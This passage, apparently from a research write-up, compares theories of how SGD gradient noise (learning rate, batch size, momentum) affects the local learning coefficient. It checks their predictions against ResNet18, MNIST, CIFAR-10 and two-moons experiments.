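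On CIFAR-10, the measure kept falling at high learning rates while accuracy dropped from 0.807 to 0.609. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a failure to converge. A network that has learned little can have low curvature because many of its weights hardly affect its predictions. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same prediction for every image is useless but highly degenerate, so its LLC estimate could be low. A high training loss could lower the estimate further.

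The LLC trend therefore need not be monotone, and an estimate that keeps falling does not always indicate better solutions. Noise could lead SGD to more degenerate parameters over a moderate range of settings and prevent it from fitting the data at all beyond that range. The LLC could also stay constant over part of the moderate range while the curvature keeps falling.

No reversal was reported in the ResNet18 sweeps, although they reach higher noise scales. If the least noisy ResNet18 run is assigned a noise scale of 1, the reversal on MNIST occurs at 80, and the ResNet18 runs with a momentum of 0.9 go up to 640. The two scales are not directly comparable, because ResNet18's normalization layers let its weights grow, which reduces the effect of each step. Extending the ResNet18 sweeps until training accuracy falls would show whether the estimate rises, levels off or keeps dropping.

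## What theories of gradient noise predict for the coefficient

Measurements of curvature and rank cannot show whether noisier training lowers the LLC itself. Theory can address this more directly, because in a simple enough model one can calculate both the training path and the LLC at each point along it. The theories disagree, largely because they assume different kinds of noise. Most leave out momentum, so the predictions for μ below assume that momentum only raises the effective learning rate to η/(1−μ).

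### Noise of equal strength in every direction

In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Martin Larsson studies a point that moves down the gradient while noise pushes it equally hard in every direction, as in SGLD. The point starts at zero loss, and the noise is weak enough that it stays close to the set of zero-loss parameters. Larsson divides this set by LLC and finds that the motion is strongly biased towards the parts with a lower LLC.

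The loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on both axes, shows how the pull arises. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the axis w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis w₂ = 0. Suppose the point starts on the axis w₁ = 0, the floor of a valley with curvature 2w₂⁴. The valley is narrower where w₂ is larger, so whenever noise moves the point off the floor, the gradient pushes it towards smaller w₂ as well as back to the floor. If the noise adds variance s² per unit of training time in each direction, the push on w₂ averages −s²/w₂. This push grows without limit near the origin, and the point gets there after an average training time of w₂²/s², where w₂ is the starting value. It then stays on the other axis, where the LLC is lower.

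The settings η, B and μ affect the speed of this motion but not its direction. The squared distance covered is proportional to the noise scale times the training time. With a fixed number of steps, that product rises 1,600-fold across the ResNet18 learning-rate sweep, 100-fold across the momentum sweep and 64-fold across the batch-size sweep. Noisier runs would be more likely to reach a part with a lower LLC before training stops, so the theory predicts a monotone trend in the LLC for all three settings. But the LLC would fall in jumps while the curvature fell gradually, so an LLC estimate that depends on curvature could fall long before the LLC does.

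Larsson derives the motion that the process should approach as the noise weakens, but does not prove that the process approaches it. The theory also requires the loss to be real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series around every point, which excludes networks with ReLU units, such as ResNet18. The theory also excludes noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, a common model of SGD noise.

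### Noise that fades where the loss is flat

SGD's noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and it weakens in flatter regions (*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, 2026). *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Mace, 2024) examines the consequences in models with one or two parameters and pure-noise labels. In these models, the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum.

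One of their losses was (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², which is almost the same as w₁²w₂⁴ near the line w₁ = 0. Its LLC is 1/2 on the line and 1/3 at the origin. SGD drifted along the line towards the origin but slowed sharply as it approached, and had not reached it after 5,000 steps.

Repeating the valley calculation with SGD's own noise explains the slowdown. For squared error and labels of variance 1, the noise across the valley weakens in proportion to w₂⁴, just as the curvature does. The push on w₂ then averages −4νw₂³, where ν is the noise scale η/B. After a training time t,

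1/w₂² = 1/w₂(0)² + 8νt

so w₂ keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The LLC stays at 1/2 throughout, while the curvature eventually falls in proportion to 1/(νt)². Noisier training therefore ends at a flatter point and would give a lower estimate with a short SGLD chain, although the LLC has not changed.

When Corlouer and Mace changed the last factor of the loss to w₁⁴, SGD's noise vanished on the line, and SGD stopped wherever it met the line. They contrast this with the Bayesian posterior, which concentrates at the origin. However, the LLC of this loss is 1/4 both on the line and at the origin, so SGD would not reach a lower LLC by moving to the origin. The origin is more degenerate only through the logarithmic factor in the volume.

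In a one-parameter example, (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, SGD escaped from the minimum at −w₀, where the LLC is 1/2, to the one at w₀, where it is 1/4. Escape required a learning rate above about 0.007, and batch size had little effect. With w₀ = 1.8, the curvature at −w₀ is about 336, so even noise-free gradient descent is unstable there at learning rates above 0.006. The escapes may therefore be due more to step size than to noise. When the two minima had LLCs of 1/4 and 1/6, no run escaped from the one with LLC 1/4, with or without momentum.

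### Steady states and temperature

Other theories describe where SGD settles if it runs long enough. The standard argument treats SGD as Langevin sampling at a temperature T proportional to η/B, so that it visits parameters with probability density proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* lists the assumptions: small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and gradient noise that acts in every direction and changes slowly with position.

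The total probability of a region with LLC λ is then roughly proportional to T^λ exp(−L/T), where L is now the lowest loss in the region. Suppose one region has an LLC of 40 and another has an LLC of 50 but a loss lower by 0.01. Leaving out constant factors, the region with the lower LLC is more probable at T = 0.001, by a factor of about e⁵⁹. At T = 0.0001, the region with the higher LLC is more probable, by a factor of about e⁸. More noise therefore favours a lower LLC when a lower LLC comes with a higher loss.

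If the two regions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable by a factor of e⁹² at the lower temperature and e⁶⁹ at the higher one. Its advantage therefore shrinks as noise increases. Most of the ResNet18 runs reached almost zero training loss, so this theory does not explain why the noisier runs should have a lower LLC.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker extend the steady-state argument to degenerate minima. They observed that weights late in training spread more slowly than in ordinary Brownian motion, and model this as diffusion through a porous material in which the pores correspond to low-loss parameters. The LLC λ describes the pore volume, and the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly SGD spreads through it. The distance travelled after t steps grows as t^(d_s/(2λ)).

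When the effective diffusion coefficient D is constant, the steady-state density derived for SGD is proportional to exp(−ηL/D). Raising this density to a suitable power gives the likelihood of the data, so the steady state is a tempered Bayesian posterior. The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate and the same D in all directions. It also assumes that a steady state exists, which *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) disputes. That paper finds that SGD stays near a critical point along steep directions but keeps spreading along nearly flat ones over the period observed.

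The formula alone does not predict how η affects the steady state, because D also depends on the training settings. If D is proportional to η²/B, as the variance of a single SGD step suggests, the temperature D/η is proportional to η/B. If D is proportional to η/B, as in the paper's appendix, η cancels and the temperature is proportional to 1/B.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker instead relate the learning rate to the spectral dimension, d_s. In their MNIST experiments, the learning rate correlated more strongly with d_s than with the LLC estimate. But they calculate d_s as twice the LLC estimate times the slope of a line fitted to the growth of distance on logarithmic axes, so the two quantities are not independent. Their theory also predicts that d_s cannot exceed the LLC, which held in their experiments. With d_s calculated this way, the inequality only requires the slope to be at most 1/2,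 whatever the LLC estimate is, so the result supports slow diffusion but is not evidence about the LLC.

### The two-moons experiment

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with the Bayesian posterior on the two-moons data, in which a classifier has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 networks from different random initializations on 512 points. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 200 passes over the data with η = 0.01 and B = 128. They discarded the runs that had not converged, estimated the LLC of the others and grouped the solutions into clusters. To sample from the posterior, they ran SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC estimates.

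The SGD solutions mostly had low LLC estimates. SGD over-represented one cluster relative to the posterior, but the two distributions agreed closely after tempering, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

Part of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. The tempering depends on a length scale that was chosen by checking how well the theory matched the SGD runs. Starting SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest estimates also keeps the sampled posterior close to those solutions. It is also doubtful that training reached a steady state, because 200 passes amount to only 800 steps and a training time of 8, so the weights would hardly have moved along directions with curvature well below 0.1.

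The low estimates may partly reflect small curvatures. With 512 examples and a localization strength of 100, even a perfect sampler would largely miss directions with curvatures well below 1.2. All 500 networks were trained with the same η and B, so the experiment does not test whether noisier training lowers the estimate.

A further difficulty is that networks able to fit all their training data may not have a steady temperature. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, trained convolutional networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, with a batch size of 128 and a fixed weight norm. In the small network, which could not fit all the images, the temperature inferred from the loss and the spread of the weights rose steadily with the learning rate. The large network behaved similarly at moderate learning rates, but at low ones it kept converging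 towards a minimum and its temperature decayed towards zero. The ResNet18 runs that reached almost zero loss resemble the large network at low learning rates.

### Linear networks

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analyse networks that start from small weights and learn the singular values of a target matrix one after another, largest first. They assume that the network's singular directions match the target's and that neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning that they have the same singular values. In a network with K layers, let a be the current strength of one of these components and s its target. The variance that SGD's noise adds to a per unit of training time is

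(η/B) K² (2(s − a)² + σ²) a^(4(K−1)/K)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Experiments confirmed that the peak noise rises in proportion to η and 1/B. It occurs before the network has fully learned the component. Without label noise, the noise vanishes at a = s, and SGD reaches the same solution as noise-free training. With label noise, a fluctuates around a value close to s. For two layers, s = 1, σ² = 0.1, η = 0.005 and B = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.02. Noise changed how long learning took, but not the order.

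This theory predicts no effect on the LLC, but that result follows largely from the balance assumption. In the linear network with ten units per layer and a correct product of rank 1, balance means both matrices have rank 1 at a perfect fit. The LLC is then 40, the lowest possible value, so noise cannot lower it.

Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, reach a different conclusion for two-layer linear networks with label noise. Gradient descent preserves the weights' initial rank, while SGD lowers it from any starting point. In their equations, a repulsive force between the eigenvalues of a parameter matrix causes the loss of rank. In the ten-unit network, lower ranks could reduce the LLC from 50 towards 40. This is the strongest theoretical case that SGD's own noise can lower the LLC, provided the ranks fall exactly, not just approximately.

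Noise can also affect which solution SGD reaches when all the solutions have the same LLC. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for a network whose output depends on the product w₁w₂. Each SGD step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²g², where g is the minibatch gradient with respect to the product. If the labels are noisy, g does not vanish at the best fit, so the two weights drift towards equal size. For a correct product of 2 and squared error, this drift lowers the curvature to its minimum of 8, but the LLC is 1/2 at every solution.

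*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of selection in larger linear networks that learn to copy their input from noisy labels. Each layer adds a learned correction to its input. The paper approximates SGD as minimizing the loss plus a second term, which at the exact solutions equals η/(4B) times the average squared gradient norm of single examples. Without weight decay, changing η or B rescales this term but doesn't move its minimum, so these settings affect how fast the network drifts but not where it ends up. With 16 inputs, the LLC is 128 at every exact solution.

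They also wrote each layer's correction as a product of two matrices, and SGD then drove the corrections to zero. When all the factors are zero, every second derivative of the average loss is zero, so a short SGLD chain would return an estimate close to zero, even though the LLC is still 128. The one-input version shows why, because its loss near zero is approximately (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)², and the volume in which this stays below δ shrinks as √δ, as it does around the other solutions.

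### Predictions compared with the experiments

The next table compares the theories' predictions for noisier training. The last column assumes a short SGLD chain and leaves out the bias from excess loss, which can lower the estimate under any of the theories.

| Theory | Role of the training settings | LLC | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in every direction (Larsson) | Noise scale sets the speed | Lower, in jumps | Lower, possibly before the LLC falls |
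| SGD noise in a narrowing valley (Corlouer and Mace) | Noise scale sets the speed | Unchanged in finite time | Lower |
| Escape from a sharp minimum (Corlouer and Mace) | Threshold in η, little effect of B | Lower | Lower |
| Steady state with T proportional to η/B | Noise scale sets the temperature | Lower only if it costs loss | Same direction as the LLC |
| Porous diffusion (Hennick and De Baerdemacker) | η affects how the weights spread | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
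| Balanced linear networks (Corlouer and colleagues) | η/B sets the size of fluctuations | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss of rank in linear networks (Varre and colleagues) | Needs label noise | Lower if rank is lost exactly | Lower |
| Choice among exact solutions (Arditi and colleagues) | η/B sets the speed | Unchanged | Usually lower |

The ResNet18 trend fits several of these theories, including some in which the LLC never changes. The theories based on a slow drift also predict that two runs will have drifted equally far when the noise scale multiplied by the training time is the same. In the learning-rate sweep, this holds for η = 0.1 after 7,000 steps and η = 0.05 after 28,000 steps, and Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at both points. Similar estimates would support a drift. If each run had instead settled into a steady state, its estimate should depend on its noise scale and stop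 changing with time.

A long drift also needs noise that persists at the minimum, which is why many of these models include label noise. ResNet18 fitted almost all its training labels, so its gradient noise faded, and any drift would mostly have happened before that.

The predictions for momentum have the least theoretical support. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Jagannath, Jones-McCormick and Sarangian, 2025) provides a framework for comparing SGD with and without momentum in high dimensions, but Arditi and colleagues list momentum among the extensions their theory still needs. The trend in the momentum sweep is nevertheless in the direction that a higher effective learning rate would produce.
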